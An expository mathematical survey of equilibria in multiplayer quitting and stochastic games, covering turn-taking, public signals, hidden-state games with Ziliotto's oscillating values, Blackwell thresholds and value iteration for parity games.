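Tiny quitting probabilities don't solve the problem even approximately. Simultaneous quits would be so rare that the three payoffs would add up to about 4, the total after a lone quit. But players who sometimes quit and sometimes wait must expect the same payoff from both, so each would expect 1, for a total of 3. With a stopping probability s, the stages before anybody quits, which pay 0, lower the total from about 4 to about 3. Everyone quits with probability of about s at each stage, so these stages carry a quarter of the total weight, and each player expects about 1. As s goes to zero, these strategies approach never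 quitting, which pays 0.

The players can take turns instead. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at stage 1, player 2 does so at stage 2, player 3 at stage 3, and then it is player 1's turn again. Let a, b and c be the expected payoffs of the player whose turn it is, the next player and the remaining one. If the first player doesn't quit, the turn passes on and all three change roles, so

- a = ½ · 1 + ½c
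- b = ½ · 3 + ½a
- c = ½ · 0 + ½b

The solution is a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, so the payoffs at the start are (1, 2, 1).

No player can gain by deviating at a single stage. At stage 1, player 1 gets 1 by quitting and expects 1 by continuing. Player 2 expects 2 by continuing but only 1/2 by quitting, which gives 1 if player 1 continues and 0 if player 1 also quits. Player 3 expects 1 by continuing and would also get 1 by quitting, whether or not player 1 quits. The same argument applies at the other stages with the players' roles rotated. Play ends with probability 1 even if one player never quits, so no player can gain by deviating at several stages either. This is therefore an exact equilibrium in Markov strategies.

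The players can also spread each turn over many stages. For example, player 1 could quit with probability 1% at each of 69 stages, for a total chance of about 50%. A player who quits out of turn then has at most a 1% chance of quitting at the same time as somebody else, so the payoffs from simultaneous quits hardly matter. Turn-taking becomes an ε-equilibrium for families of games with the same payoffs from lone quits.

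In 1999 Solan proved that every three-player absorbing game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. The proof starts from discounted equilibria of a slightly modified game and lets the discount rate go to zero. If play still reaches an absorbing state under the limit strategies, they form an approximate equilibrium when combined with suitable threats. If play would stay in the open state forever, the players can either leave it in a way that satisfies everyone or take turns, as in the example of Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze.

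### Where taking turns fails

In 2002 Solan and Vieille published a quitting game with four players in which the lone quits pay as follows.

| Who quits alone | Payoffs to players 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1, 4, 0, 0 |
| Player 2 | 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Player 3 | 0, 0, 1, 4 |
| Player 4 | 0, 0, 4, 1 |

The players form two pairs. A player who quits gets 1, the partner gets 4, and the other pair gets nothing.

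Suppose the players take turns and spread each turn over many stages. Anyone can get about 1 by quitting at any time, so every player must always expect at least 1 from the rest of the game. A player in the middle of a turn must expect exactly 1, or they would prefer not to quit. Let player 3 have the first turn. Players 1 and 2 get 0 if player 3 quits, so they must expect more than 1 if the turn ends without a quit, or they would have quit before it. But then neither of them is willing to take the next turn. Player 4 can't take it either, because player 3 expects exactly 1 when the first turn ends and would get 4 if player 4 quit, so player 3 would have to expect less than the minimum of 1 after player 4's turn.

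Turn-taking therefore fails after one turn. Letting several players quit during the same stages, each with a tiny probability, doesn't help. In any approximate equilibrium of this game, somebody must quit with a probability that isn't tiny at some stages, so the payoffs from simultaneous quits matter. Solan and Vieille found that the simplest equilibrium repeats a pattern of two stages. They argued that none of the methods then known for proving existence with many players could therefore work in general.

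### A public coin toss

The four players could take turns if they could all see the same coin tosses. One toss decides whether player 3 or player 4 has a turn. That player quits with a total probability of 1/3, spread over many stages. If that player does not quit, another toss decides between players 1 and 2, and so on. The expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
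|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss between 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Player 3 wins the toss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 3's turn ends without a quit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 wins the next toss | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1's turn ends without a quit | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The second row follows from the third, because player 3 quits with probability 1/3: ⅓(0, 0, 1, 4) + ⅔(1.5, 1.5, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 2). The last row is the same as the first, so the cycle can continue until somebody quits. Nobody expects less than 1, and the player whose turn it is always expects exactly 1. During player 3's turn, players 1 and 2 wait because each has an even chance that the other will have to quit next. If the order were fixed, the player due next would expect too little to make waiting worthwhile.

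An equilibrium that relies on such public signals is called a *sunspot equilibrium*, after an economic term for public events that matter only because people coordinate on them. Solan and Solan proved in 2020 that every quitting game, with any number of players, has a sunspot ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, as Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026) recount in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*. In these equilibria, the signals determine which player may quit at a given stage and with what small probability.

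Their proof uses a *linear complementarity problem*. Let Rᵢ be the list of payoffs when player i quits alone, and let q be an arbitrary list of payoffs for waiting. The problem is to find weights z₀, z₁, …, zₙ that are not negative and add up to one, such that the average

w = z₀q + z₁R₁ + … + zₙRₙ

gives every player at least their payoff from quitting alone, and exactly that payoff if their own weight is positive. The weight zᵢ is the share of outcomes in which player i quits, and z₀ is the share that goes to waiting. In the three-player example with q = (0, 0, 0), all four weights are 1/4 and w = (1, 1, 1). These are the limits of the discounted equilibrium found above, in which a quarter of the weight falls on waiting.

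The square table with the columns R₁, …, Rₙ is a *Q-matrix* if the problem has a solution for every q. Suppose it has none for some q, and consider stationary equilibria of the discounted games in which waiting gives payoff q, as s goes to zero. If all the quitting probabilities went to zero, the limit would be a solution, so at least one must stay away from zero. Play therefore ends under the limit strategies, and Solan and Solan obtain an ordinary ε-equilibrium without public signals. If the table is a Q-matrix, they can always find a next player to quit, but they need the signals to choose between several continuations.

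### When the players can make their own coin toss

In a quitting game, the players can't produce the public signal themselves. As long as play goes on, everyone has continued at every stage, so the players learn nothing they could use as a coin toss. A small change to the rules can remove this obstacle.

Suppose two players each have two ways to continue. At an agreed stage, each picks one at random, and everyone checks whether the choices match. If either player picks with equal probabilities, the result is a fair coin toss whatever the other does, so neither can bias it alone. In 2020, Solan and two co-authors used a more general version of this device to prove that quitting games with at least two such players have an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0.

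Random events from outside can serve the same purpose. Simon and colleagues study *stopping games*, in which the payoffs from stopping may change from stage to stage, and all players receive the same news about them. They prove that a stopping game with any number of players has an ε-equilibrium if the payoffs are integrable (roughly, extremely large ones are rare enough) and the future news always contains enough randomness. The randomness condition holds if the players see a fresh toss of a fair coin at every stage, or of a coin that lands heads a third of the time, even if the tosses have nothing to do with the payoffs. The players wait for a block of stages and use the results of the tosses in place of the public signal.

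The condition fails if the chance of heads starts at 1/2 and halves at every stage. The probability that heads never comes up is about 0.29, and late tosses are too predictable for the players to use them to randomise.

Simon and colleagues also prove that every stopping game with three players has an ε-equilibrium, however little news there is. Three players can take turns in a fixed order like the one in Solan's 1999 proof. Shmaya and Solan had proved existence for two players in 2004. It is unknown whether the result holds for four or more players without the condition on the news. The difficulty comes entirely from the games' unlimited length, because backward induction gives an ε-equilibrium whenever the number of stages is finite.

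### Working backwards without a last stage

Another approach imitates backward induction in a game that has no end. Given a list w of imaginary payoffs that the players would receive if play survived a block of stages, f(w) is the list of payoffs from an approximate equilibrium of that block in which play has some chance of ending. Applying f again gives the payoffs when another block is added before the first, and so on. With enough blocks, play is almost certain to end before the players could collect the imaginary payoffs, so the choice of w no longer matters.

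In the three-player example, if play after stage 1 is worth (1, 1, 2) and stage 1 is player 1's turn, the game is worth (1, 2, 1) at the start. Repeating the method produces the cycle of turns.

In 2001 Solan and Vieille used this approach for quitting games in which players never get more by quitting with others than by quitting alone. In 2012 Simon showed that approximate equilibria exist in a larger class of quitting games if a question in topology about such sequences has a positive answer.

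Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, extended the method to many absorbing games with any number of players. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- Play can leave only one state, and the players earn nothing while they are in it.
- All payoffs in absorbing states are positive, so that never reaching one is the worst outcome for everybody.
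- No group of safe action combinations is *rectangular*.

An action combination is safe here if it is certain to keep play in the open state. Connect two safe combinations if they differ in only one player's action. A connected group is rectangular if it contains every combination of certain actions for player 1, certain actions for player 2, and so on. If two players have a key each, and play ends only when both turn their keys at the same stage, the three safe combinations form an L-shape and not a rectangle. (This example would be easy to solve, because both players could simply turn their keys.)

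In a group that isn't rectangular, the players always have a *joint exit*, a way to end the game that requires several of them to change their actions at once. Solan's 1999 paper shows how players can use such an exit. In a two-player example from the 2025 paper, player 1 can't end the game alone, but player 2 can, with payoffs (1/2, 1/4). If both switch to certain other actions, the payoffs are (1/2, 1/2).

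If each player switches with a probability of 1% at every stage, they switch simultaneously once in 10,000 stages on average, and by then each will have switched alone about 100 times. The players can therefore count each other's switches and punish anyone who switches much too often or too rarely. With a smaller probability, they have more switches to count before the game ends. Player 2 has no reason to end the game alone for 1/4 when the joint exit gives 1/2, so (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium payoff.

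More generally, the problem is solved if some joint exit gives every player at least what he or she could get by ending the game alone. Solan and Vieille therefore assume that no such exit exists and construct f(w) in one of three ways, depending on w.

1. At some safe combination, which may involve randomising, every player finds waiting for w at least as good as ending the game alone, and one player finds the two equally good. That player ends the game with a small total probability during the block.
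2. If everybody strictly prefers to wait whenever nobody prefers to end the game alone, the players use a joint exit. It pays at least one of them badly, so they use it only until somebody's expected payoff has fallen to what that player could get alone.
3. At every safe combination, somebody would rather end the game alone. Then any Nash equilibrium of the one-stage game with continuation payoffs w gives play a positive chance of ending, and the players use this equilibrium for one stage.

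The assumption about rectangles ensures that a suitable joint exit exists in the second case. Starting from payoffs of 1 for everybody, the highest possible in the paper's scaling, the proof joins enough blocks that play almost certainly ends. It also keeps the total error across blocks small, because small gains from cheating in many blocks could otherwise add up to a large one. This gives an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. Since the expected average payoff in these games never falls as the number of stages grows, the limits of these payoffs are also uniform equilibrium payoffs.

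The theorem does not cover quitting games, because their only safe combination is the one in which everybody continues, and a single combination is a rectangle. Quitting games have no joint exit, since any player can end the game alone. The 2020 result on players with several ways to continue covers some rectangular cases, but only if there is a single group of safe combinations, each player has exactly one other action, and every combination ends play with probability 0 or 1.

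In a companion paper, Solan and Vieille prove that every positive recursive stochastic game has an undiscounted equilibrium payoff if the players observe public signals. Their result covers games with several states that play can leave and return to.

### Private recommendations

In an *extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, a mediator sends each player a private recommendation at every stage, and nobody can gain by ignoring it. Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite stochastic game has ε-equilibria of this kind. Neyman notes that they can be chosen so that payoffs stay approximately the same in all sufficiently long games.

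The construction starts with a plan that always leaves every player with at least roughly their minmax level, found by adapting Mertens and Neyman's method for zero-sum games. The mediator then randomises for the players and privately tells each one which action to take. At the next stage, everyone learns what the mediator recommended to each player. This immediately exposes any player who took a different action, and the others punish that player from then on. The players therefore no longer need statistical tests, which have trouble detecting a small bias before play ends.

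A mediator who speaks only once, before the game begins, is less useful because the players get no recommendations during play. Solan and Vohra proved in 2002 that equilibria with a single private message to each player exist in all absorbing games. According to Solan and Vieille, nobody has extended this to all stochastic games.

### The general question

It is unknown whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium payoff without signals or a mediator. Neyman called this "a foundational open problem in game theory" in July 2026. The problem is open even for four-player quitting games, which have only one state that play can leave and two actions per player.

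No proof or counterexample is known for this problem, although AI systems settled many old mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced a large release of results on 6 October, doesn't mention it. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of 103 groups of results from that release, includes one group on stochastic games, but that group is about fast algorithms rather than the existence of equilibria. The full release is several times larger, so the selection alone can't rule out a relevant result. The three discoveries in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, concern other fields. In November, Simon and colleagues still listed the problem as unresolved for stopping games with more than three players. Stopping games include all quitting games.

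A counterexample exists in continuous time, where players can stop at any moment instead of only at separate stages. In 2005, Laraki, Solan and Vieille found a three-player game of this kind that has no ε-equilibrium for small ε, although its payoffs never change over time. But every three-player stopping game with separate stages has an ε-equilibrium.

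## What if the players cannot see the state?

Mertens and Neyman's theorem covers every finite two-player zero-sum game in which both players see the current state. In practice, players often can't see it: fishing companies, for example, see what they catch but not how many fish are left. In a *hidden stochastic game*, the players see each other's actions and, after every stage, a public signal that may carry information about the state. If the signals carry no information, the game is *blind*.

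### A game played on beliefs

Both players have seen the same actions and signals, so they assign the same probabilities to the states. These probabilities are their common *belief*. Suppose the fish stock is equally likely to be healthy or depleted, and a poor catch has probability 0.2 with a healthy stock and 0.8 with a depleted one. After one poor catch, the probability of a healthy stock is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. After a second, it is about 0.06, if the stock hasn't changed between catches.

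The belief can serve as the state of a new game. The players always know the belief, and together with their actions it determines the expected payoff and the probabilities of the next belief. The new game has the same values as the original, both for a fixed number of stages and with discounting. But it has infinitely many states, even if the original has only two.

With a positive stopping probability s, Shapley's operator is still a contraction, so each belief has exactly one value, and the players have optimal strategies that depend only on the belief. The arguments for endless games, however, no longer work. Bewley and Kohlberg's proof that the discounted values converge as s goes to zero requires finitely many polynomial conditions, and now there are infinitely many. Mertens and Neyman's strategy relies on the discounted values moving only a finite total distance, which is no longer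 guaranteed.

### A value that never settles

Mertens conjectured in 1986 that the values of long zero-sum games converge even when the players have only partial information, if there are finitely many states, actions and signals. He also conjectured that a player who sees everything the opponent sees can guarantee the limit in all long games. Ziliotto (2016), in *Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, refuted both conjectures with a game that has seven states and two actions per player. The players have the same information and know the payoffs, and only one of them has a choice at any stage.

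The game has two sides. Player 1 controls the first side, where player 1's payoff is 0 at every stage, and wants to leave it. Player 2 controls the second side, where player 1's payoff is 1 at every stage, and also wants to leave. At each stage, the player in control either waits or tries to leave. If the hidden state is safe, an attempt to leave moves play to the other side. If it is dangerous, the attempt moves play to an absorbing state, where the payoff stays the same as on the current side forever.

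When play arrives on a side, the state is certainly dangerous. Each stage of waiting produces one of two equally likely signals, heads or tails. On player 1's side, heads halves the probability of danger, and tails makes it certain again. After n heads in a row, the risk of leaving is therefore 2⁻ⁿ. A run of n heads takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 stages on average, so player 1 has to wait about 2,000 stages on average to reduce the risk to 1/1,024.

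Player 2 faces the same problem, except that the risk falls only after every second head, and then by a factor of four. Player 1 can choose among the risks 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, but player 2 can choose only among 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on.

To see why this matters, read s again as the chance that play stops after each stage. Player 1's discounted score is then the probability that play stops at a stage that pays 1. A visit to a player's own side can end badly in two ways: play may stop while the player waits, or the attempt to leave may fail. If the player leaves at risk x, the wait takes about 2/x stages, so the probability of a bad end is roughly

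x + 2s/x.

This is smallest at x = √(2s), where it equals 2√(2s). A risk twice or half as large raises it to 2.5√(2s).

For small s, play usually goes back and forth many times before one player has a bad end. Player 1's score is then close to player 2's probability of a bad end per visit, divided by the sum of both players' probabilities. This is 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2 if both players can choose the ideal risk, and 2.5/(2 + 2.5) = 5/9 if only player 1 can. Ziliotto's exact formula gives the following values when play starts on player 2's side.

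| Stopping probability s | Ideal risk | Player 1's choice | Player 2's choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/131,072 | 1/256 | 1/256 | 1/256 | 0.502 |
| 1/524,288 | 1/512 | 1/512 | 1/1,024 | 0.556 |
| 1/2,097,152 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 0.500 |
| 1/8,388,608 | 1/2,048 | 1/2,048 | 1/4,096 | 0.556 |

Each time s falls by a factor of four, the ideal risk halves, and player 2 can choose it only every other time. The value keeps swinging between about 1/2 and 5/9, so the total distance it moves is infinite. The game has no uniform value either, because Neyman and Sorin proved that the discounted values would converge to it if it existed.

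Ziliotto's second example extends the result to games with a known number of stages. The risk now falls only after every k heads for player 1 and every 2k heads for player 2. The discounted value swings between 1/2 and a higher level, which is 0.94 for k = 5 and approaches 1 as k grows. It also stays near each level over a wider range of s. The value of an n-stage game depends on the values of all the shorter games that remain during play. If the discounted value is nearly constant over a long range of s down to 1/n, the n-stage value is close to it. So for large enough k, the n-stage values do not converge.

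The problem remains if the players receive no signals, or if one player receives better ones. In a blind version of the game, each player has two ways to wait, and whether their choices match takes the place of heads and tails. Neither player can bias the result if the other chooses at random. In another version, player 2 sees the state and player 1 sees only the actions. Ziliotto even obtains the same two limits, 1/2 and 5/9, in a game where both players see everything but have infinitely many actions.

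Limits do exist in some classes of games with hidden information. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) lists several, including absorbing games, for which Ziliotto proved convergence in 2024.

The length of a stage can also matter when the state is hidden. Suppose the players act more often, while the payoff and the chance that the state changes at each stage shrink in proportion. If the players see the state, this does not change the limit of the discounted values as s goes to zero. Novikov (2024), in *Zero-Sum State-Blind Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration*, gives a blind game in which the limit does change.

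### Why no algorithm can approximate every long-run value

With only one player, the oscillation cannot occur. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite one-player problem with a hidden state has a uniform value. But Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can approximate this value in all cases, even if the player receives no signals (cited in Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2026, *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*).

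A player who receives no signals can only follow a list of actions. One can design a problem in which this list records a computer program running until it halts, and the hidden state's random transitions are used to check the record. Finitely many states can't store a long record, but random transitions can compare the lengths of two stretches of it with a small chance of error. The player earns 1 forever if the record passes and 0 forever if it fails.

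If the program halts, the player can write a correct record as often as the checks require, so the value is close to 1. If it never halts, any record of it halting contains a mistake, so the value is close to 0. An algorithm that approximated the value could therefore be used to decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. The result also holds for two-player games, because a one-player problem is a two-player game in which the second player's actions have no effect.

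The difficulty comes from the unlimited length. When s is known, one can cut the problem off at a late stage and solve the resulting finite problem. The discounted values converge to the uniform value as s goes to zero, but no algorithm can compute in every case how small s must be for a given accuracy.

The same obstacle applies to the amount of memory a player needs. *Robustness of Solutions in Game Theory* (Saona Urmeneta, 2025) presents a proof that a single player can always get within ε of the long-run value with finite memory. But no computable bound on the size of that memory can exist, because an algorithm could then approximate the value by searching through the strategies that use that much memory.

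### Games that keep returning to the same belief

Chatterjee and colleagues identify a class of two-player games that have a uniform value and an algorithm to approximate it. They adapt a condition that Doeblin introduced for Markov chains, which are random processes without players. For every ε > 0, there must be a number of stages m and a probability δ > 0 such that, whatever strategies the players use, their belief after m stages is within ε of some target belief with probability at least δ. The target may depend on the strategies but not on the starting belief.

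One of the paper's examples can describe a machine that is either working or broken. At each stage, a repair crew comes with probability 1/2 and leaves the machine working. Everyone sees whether the crew comes, and if it doesn't, the machine stays as it was. Whatever people believed before, they have a 50% chance of knowing after one stage that the machine works. Two people with different starting beliefs may disagree for a long time if the crew stays away, but the condition requires only a positive probability of a reset.

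The proof turns the game into one with finitely many states by dividing play into long blocks. The players update their belief exactly within each block, then round it to the nearest point on a finite grid before the next block starts. A state of the new game records the rounded belief at the start of the block and everything the players have seen since. Mertens and Neyman's theorem applies to this game.

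The rounding errors could add up over many blocks, but the condition prevents this. Suppose the players use the same strategies in the original game and the rounded one. After every m stages, the beliefs in both games are close to the same target with probability at least δ². A block contains many runs of m stages, so the two beliefs almost certainly come close to each other early in the block. The players then use the same strategies in both games for the rest of the block, and the average payoffs hardly differ. The same happens in each new block, so the error per stage stays small however long the game lasts. Finer grids and longer blocks bring the rounded game's value as close as desired to the uniform value of the original.

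This also gives an algorithm if one can compute m and δ for each ε, but it is far from practical. The machine has only two hidden states and no decisions, yet for ε = 0.01 the paper's formulas give blocks of 340,000 stages. The rounded game needs a separate state for every history within a block, so it has more than 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states. The algorithm can approximate the value to any accuracy, but no algorithm can decide in every game of this class whether the value exceeds a given number.

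The condition is also demanding, since it excludes every game with two different absorbing states. Players who start in one of these states can never reach the same belief as players who start in the other. The condition therefore excludes the Big Match and Ziliotto's game. In the games it covers, the uniform value is the same for every starting belief, so early mistakes have no lasting effect on the average payoff.

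A weaker condition requires only that the starting belief stops mattering for people who see the same long history. This condition doesn't guarantee a uniform value, because Ziliotto's game satisfies it and has none. Two stricter conditions are easier to check. One applies to blind games and holds, for example, if each pair of actions has some state that can come next from every current state. The other holds if every combination of new state and signal is always possible, whatever the players do. Whether an algorithm can check the Doeblin condition itself is an open problem.

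### When the players know different things

In most of the games so far, both players have had the same information about the state and the length. In some games discussed earlier, though, chance picks one of several payoff tables at the start and each player learns only part of the result. These are *repeated games with incomplete information on both sides*. A player who acts on private information tends to reveal it, so each player would like the other to reveal something first.

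When the players cannot see the state, the infinite game may have no value, because its *maxmin* can be lower than its *minmax*. The maxmin is the most that player 1 can guarantee in all sufficiently long games, and the minmax is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 in all such games. In a large class of these games, the values still converge as the number of stages grows if everyone knows that number, according to *Minmax and maxmin of repeated games with incomplete information* (1980). By Neyman and Sorin's result, the values converge to the same limit when the players receive public news about the length.

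This changes if the players also have different information about the game's length. *The Value of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Neyman, 2012) proves that every number between the maxmin and the minmax is then the value of some long finite game with the same payoff tables.

Suppose player 2 knows the exact length of the game and player 1 knows only the probabilities. Player 1 then needs one strategy for many possible lengths, while player 2 can choose a reply for the actual one, so for a suitable distribution of lengths player 1 can secure only about the maxmin. If only player 1 knows the exact length, the value can be close to the minmax. A public coin toss that decides which player learns the length produces the values in between, depending on how biased the coin is.

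So knowing the length can be worth as much as the gap between the minmax and the maxmin, however long the game is. In a finite zero-sum game whose state both players see, this advantage disappears as the game gets longer.

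## If the length is known only roughly, does a solution still hold?

Analysts often solve a simpler game instead of the one they care about. They cut the game off at a late stage, replace an endless game with one that will probably stop far in the future, or repeat a calculation until the numbers seem to stop changing. Cutting the game off is safe if play is likely enough to stop, and one can compute how late the cut must be. The other two shortcuts can give badly wrong answers.

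### Cutting the game off

Suppose that each player's payoff is the sum of stage payoffs between 0 and 1, and that play stops with probability at least s > 0 after every stage, whatever the players do. If we ignore payoffs after stage n, we can find an equilibrium by backward induction. Suppose the players follow it for the first n stages of the full game and do anything at all afterwards. Then no player can gain more than (1 − s)^n/s in expectation by deviating, because play continues past stage n with probability at most (1 − s)^n and then lasts at most 1/s more stages on average.

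Let A be that player's expected total over the first n stages and B the expected total after them. Play reaches stage t with probability at most (1 − s)ᵗ⁻¹, so for all strategies

0 ≤ B ≤ (1 − s)ⁿ + (1 − s)ⁿ⁺¹ + … = (1 − s)ⁿ/s.

A deviation can't raise A, because the players follow an equilibrium of the n-stage game. It can raise B by at most (1 − s)ⁿ/s, so the player can gain at most that much.

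If s = 0.05 and a gain of up to 0.01 is tolerable, n must satisfy 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.0005, so it must be at least 149 stages. With s = 0.01, it must be at least 917. The discounted sum multiplies totals by s, so the bound becomes (1 − s)ⁿ, and 90 stages are enough for s = 0.05 at the same tolerance.

This guarantee applies only at the start of the game. Play reaches stage 149 with probability about 0.0005, so what the players do there hardly affects their expected totals. But players who reach it will treat it as the last stage, although they can expect 19 more, and they might gain a lot by deviating.

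Cutting the game off can also remove equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with s = 0.05, Grim is an equilibrium of the full game but only an ε-equilibrium of the cut-off game, where players never cooperate in an exact equilibrium. Computing only exact equilibria of the cut-off game therefore gives a valid approximate equilibrium of the full game but may miss much better ones.

### Replacing an endless game by a discounted one

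If play can go on forever, s is 0 and the bound is infinite. A natural alternative is to give the game a small stopping probability and solve that version, but it is hard to know how small that probability must be.

Suppose a single player can stay at home and earn 0, or pay 1 to start a run of coin tosses, one per stage. The first tails sends the player back home, but twenty heads in a row earn the player 1 at every later stage. In the endless game, the player should keep trying, because the run of heads will come eventually and the long-run average is then 1.

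If play stops with probability s after each stage, an attempt costs 1 and brings an expected income of 2⁻²⁰(1 − s)²⁰/s. An attempt is worthwhile only if s is below about 1 in 1,048,600. With s = 1/100,000, the optimal strategy is to stay at home, which earns an average of 0 in the endless game instead of 1. Each additional head in the required run adds one state to the game and halves the largest s that gives the right answer.

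This example is simplified from one in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026), which studies two-player zero-sum games with perfect information. In these games, as noted earlier, the ranking of the strategies stops changing once s is small enough. The *Blackwell threshold* is the discount factor above which this is certain: any pair of stationary strategies that is optimal for one discount factor above the threshold is optimal for all of them, and also for the long-run average. Above the threshold, optimal strategies therefore remain optimal despite a small error in the discount factor. *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) also makes this point.

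To bound the threshold, Allamigeon and colleagues use the interest rate ρ = s/(1 − s). If a strategy is not optimal against a fixed opponent, changing its action in a single state can improve it, so they only need to compare strategies that differ in one state. If payoffs are integers and all probabilities are fractions with a common denominator M, each comparison comes down to the sign of a polynomial in ρ with integer coefficients. The threshold is a point where one of these polynomials is zero. In the example with the coins, the equation is

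2²⁰ρ(1 + ρ)¹⁹ − 1 = 0.

If no coefficient is larger than H in absolute value, a positive solution can't be smaller than 1/(H + 1), because below that value the term with the lowest power of ρ outweighs all the others together. With n states, H can grow roughly like Mⁿ⁻¹, so this argument allows thresholds exponentially close to 1, and the coin example shows that they occur. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) cites a result by Boros and others that such thresholds can occur with only one player and one random position.

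The requirement is much milder if nothing is random and only the long-run average matters. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) cites a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson that a stopping probability of 1/(8Wn³) is small enough, where n is the number of states and W is the largest absolute payoff. For 100 states and payoffs up to 10, this is one in 80 million. Doubling the number of states divides this probability by eight, whereas in the coin example doubling it roughly squares the required s.

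Gaubert and colleagues note that such thresholds don't lead to fast algorithms if the number of steps grows like 1/s. The 2026 method for contractions avoids this problem. The algorithm by Lu and colleagues also avoids it, because its number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on s, but that number grows very quickly with the number of random positions.

If the players move simultaneously, there may be no threshold. In the Big Match, player 1's optimal strategy is different for every s, and none of these strategies guarantees more than 0 in the endless game. In games that are not zero-sum, such as Sorin's example, even the equilibrium payoffs of the discounted games can converge to a payoff that is not an equilibrium payoff of the endless game.

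### Iterating until the values settle

Value iteration cuts a game off without choosing the last stage in advance. It starts from values of zero and adds one stage per round, and people commonly stop when the values hardly change. If the stopping probability is positive, the contraction inequality bounds the error using the size of the last change, but otherwise a small change is little evidence that the error is small.

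Suppose a player's score is the probability of ever reaching a target, and play reaches it with probability 0.001 at each stage and otherwise stays where it is. The true value is 1, but the first round of value iteration gives 0.001, and a rule that stops when the values change by less than 0.01 would stop there and return 0.001.

*Bounded value iteration* addresses this by running a second iteration that starts from 1. The true value always lies between the lower values from the first iteration and the upper values from the second, so once the two differ by at most 2ε, their midpoint is within ε of the true value. In this example the upper value stays at 1, and for ε = 0.01 the lower value comes within the required 0.02 of it after 3,911 rounds.

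The two iterations don't always meet, however. Let a player who wants to reach the target choose between staying put and taking a gamble, which reaches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise loses for good. The value equation is

v = max(v, 1/2),

and every number from 1/2 to 1 solves it. Iteration from below reaches 1/2, the correct value, in one round. Iteration from above starts at 1 and never moves. As with Top in Renault's game, staying put looks best because of a future payoff that never comes.

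To fix this, the algorithm has to look for groups of states where a player could stay forever without winning. The player must leave such a group to get anything, so no state in it can be worth more than the best exit. In the example, the only exit is the gamble, so the algorithm can lower the upper bound from 1 to 1/2, where it meets the lower bound.

*Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) extends this method to a larger class of endless games that computer scientists use to check whether a system keeps behaving correctly. In a *stochastic parity game*, two players, Even and Odd, move through states labelled with numbers, and chance may also influence the moves. Even wins if the lowest number that comes up infinitely often is even. For example, if we label a server's state 0 when it answers a request and 1 otherwise, then Even wins when the server never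 stops answering requests.

In these games, staying put forever can be a win or a loss. If it were a win for the player with the gamble, the correct value would be 1, the largest solution of the equation, instead of 1/2, the smallest. One game can contain both situations, so neither iteration alone can be trusted to find the correct values. Phalakarn and Hasuo's algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Update the lower and upper bounds with the one-step equation.
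2. Keep only the actions that currently look best, judging Even's by the upper bounds and Odd's by the lower ones.
3. In this smaller game, find the states from which Even wins with probability 1 and those from which Odd does.
4. Within these states, look for groups where play can stay forever. If Even wins by staying, Odd has to leave, so raise the lower bounds in the group to the value of Odd's best exit, or to 1 if Odd has none. If Odd wins by staying, lower the upper bounds to the value of Even's best exit, or to 0 if Even has none.

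In the paper's six-state example, two states have upper bounds of 0.9 and 1 after the second round's update. Odd wins if play stays in these two states, and Even's only exit is worth 0.2, so both upper bounds drop to 0.2. After the third round, the lower and upper bounds agree in all six states.

To prove that the bounds always meet, Phalakarn and Hasuo suppose that the bounds converge to different limits and consider the states where the gap is largest. The gap in a state is at most the average gap in the possible next states under the actions kept in step 2. From a state with the largest gap, every possible next state must therefore also have the largest gap, so play never leaves this set. The set must then contain a group of states in which one player wins by staying. Step 4 would still change a bound there, contradicting the assumption that the bounds had converged. The algorithm therefore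 always stops with an answer of the desired accuracy, but the proof does not limit the number of rounds.

### When the weights are only roughly known

So far the analyst has chosen to change the game's length. In practice, the players may also be unsure of the length or disagree about it. Neyman's July 2026 paper on robust optimization examines when a solution still holds despite such errors.

He describes how each player values time with an *impatient valuation*, a list of weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ … that add up to one. Different players may have different weights. Random lengths with a finite mean produce exactly these lists, and the mean length is 1/w₁. His results therefore also apply when players know the length only roughly, provided the length does not depend on their actions and they learn nothing about it during play except that the game is still going on.

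The distance between two valuations is the largest difference between their weights at any single stage.

| Two possible lengths | Distance |
|---|---|
| Exactly 4 stages, or exactly 5 | 0.2 |
| Exactly 4 stages, or stopping with probability 1/4 | 0.145 |
| Exactly 1,000 stages, or exactly 10,000 | 0.0009 |

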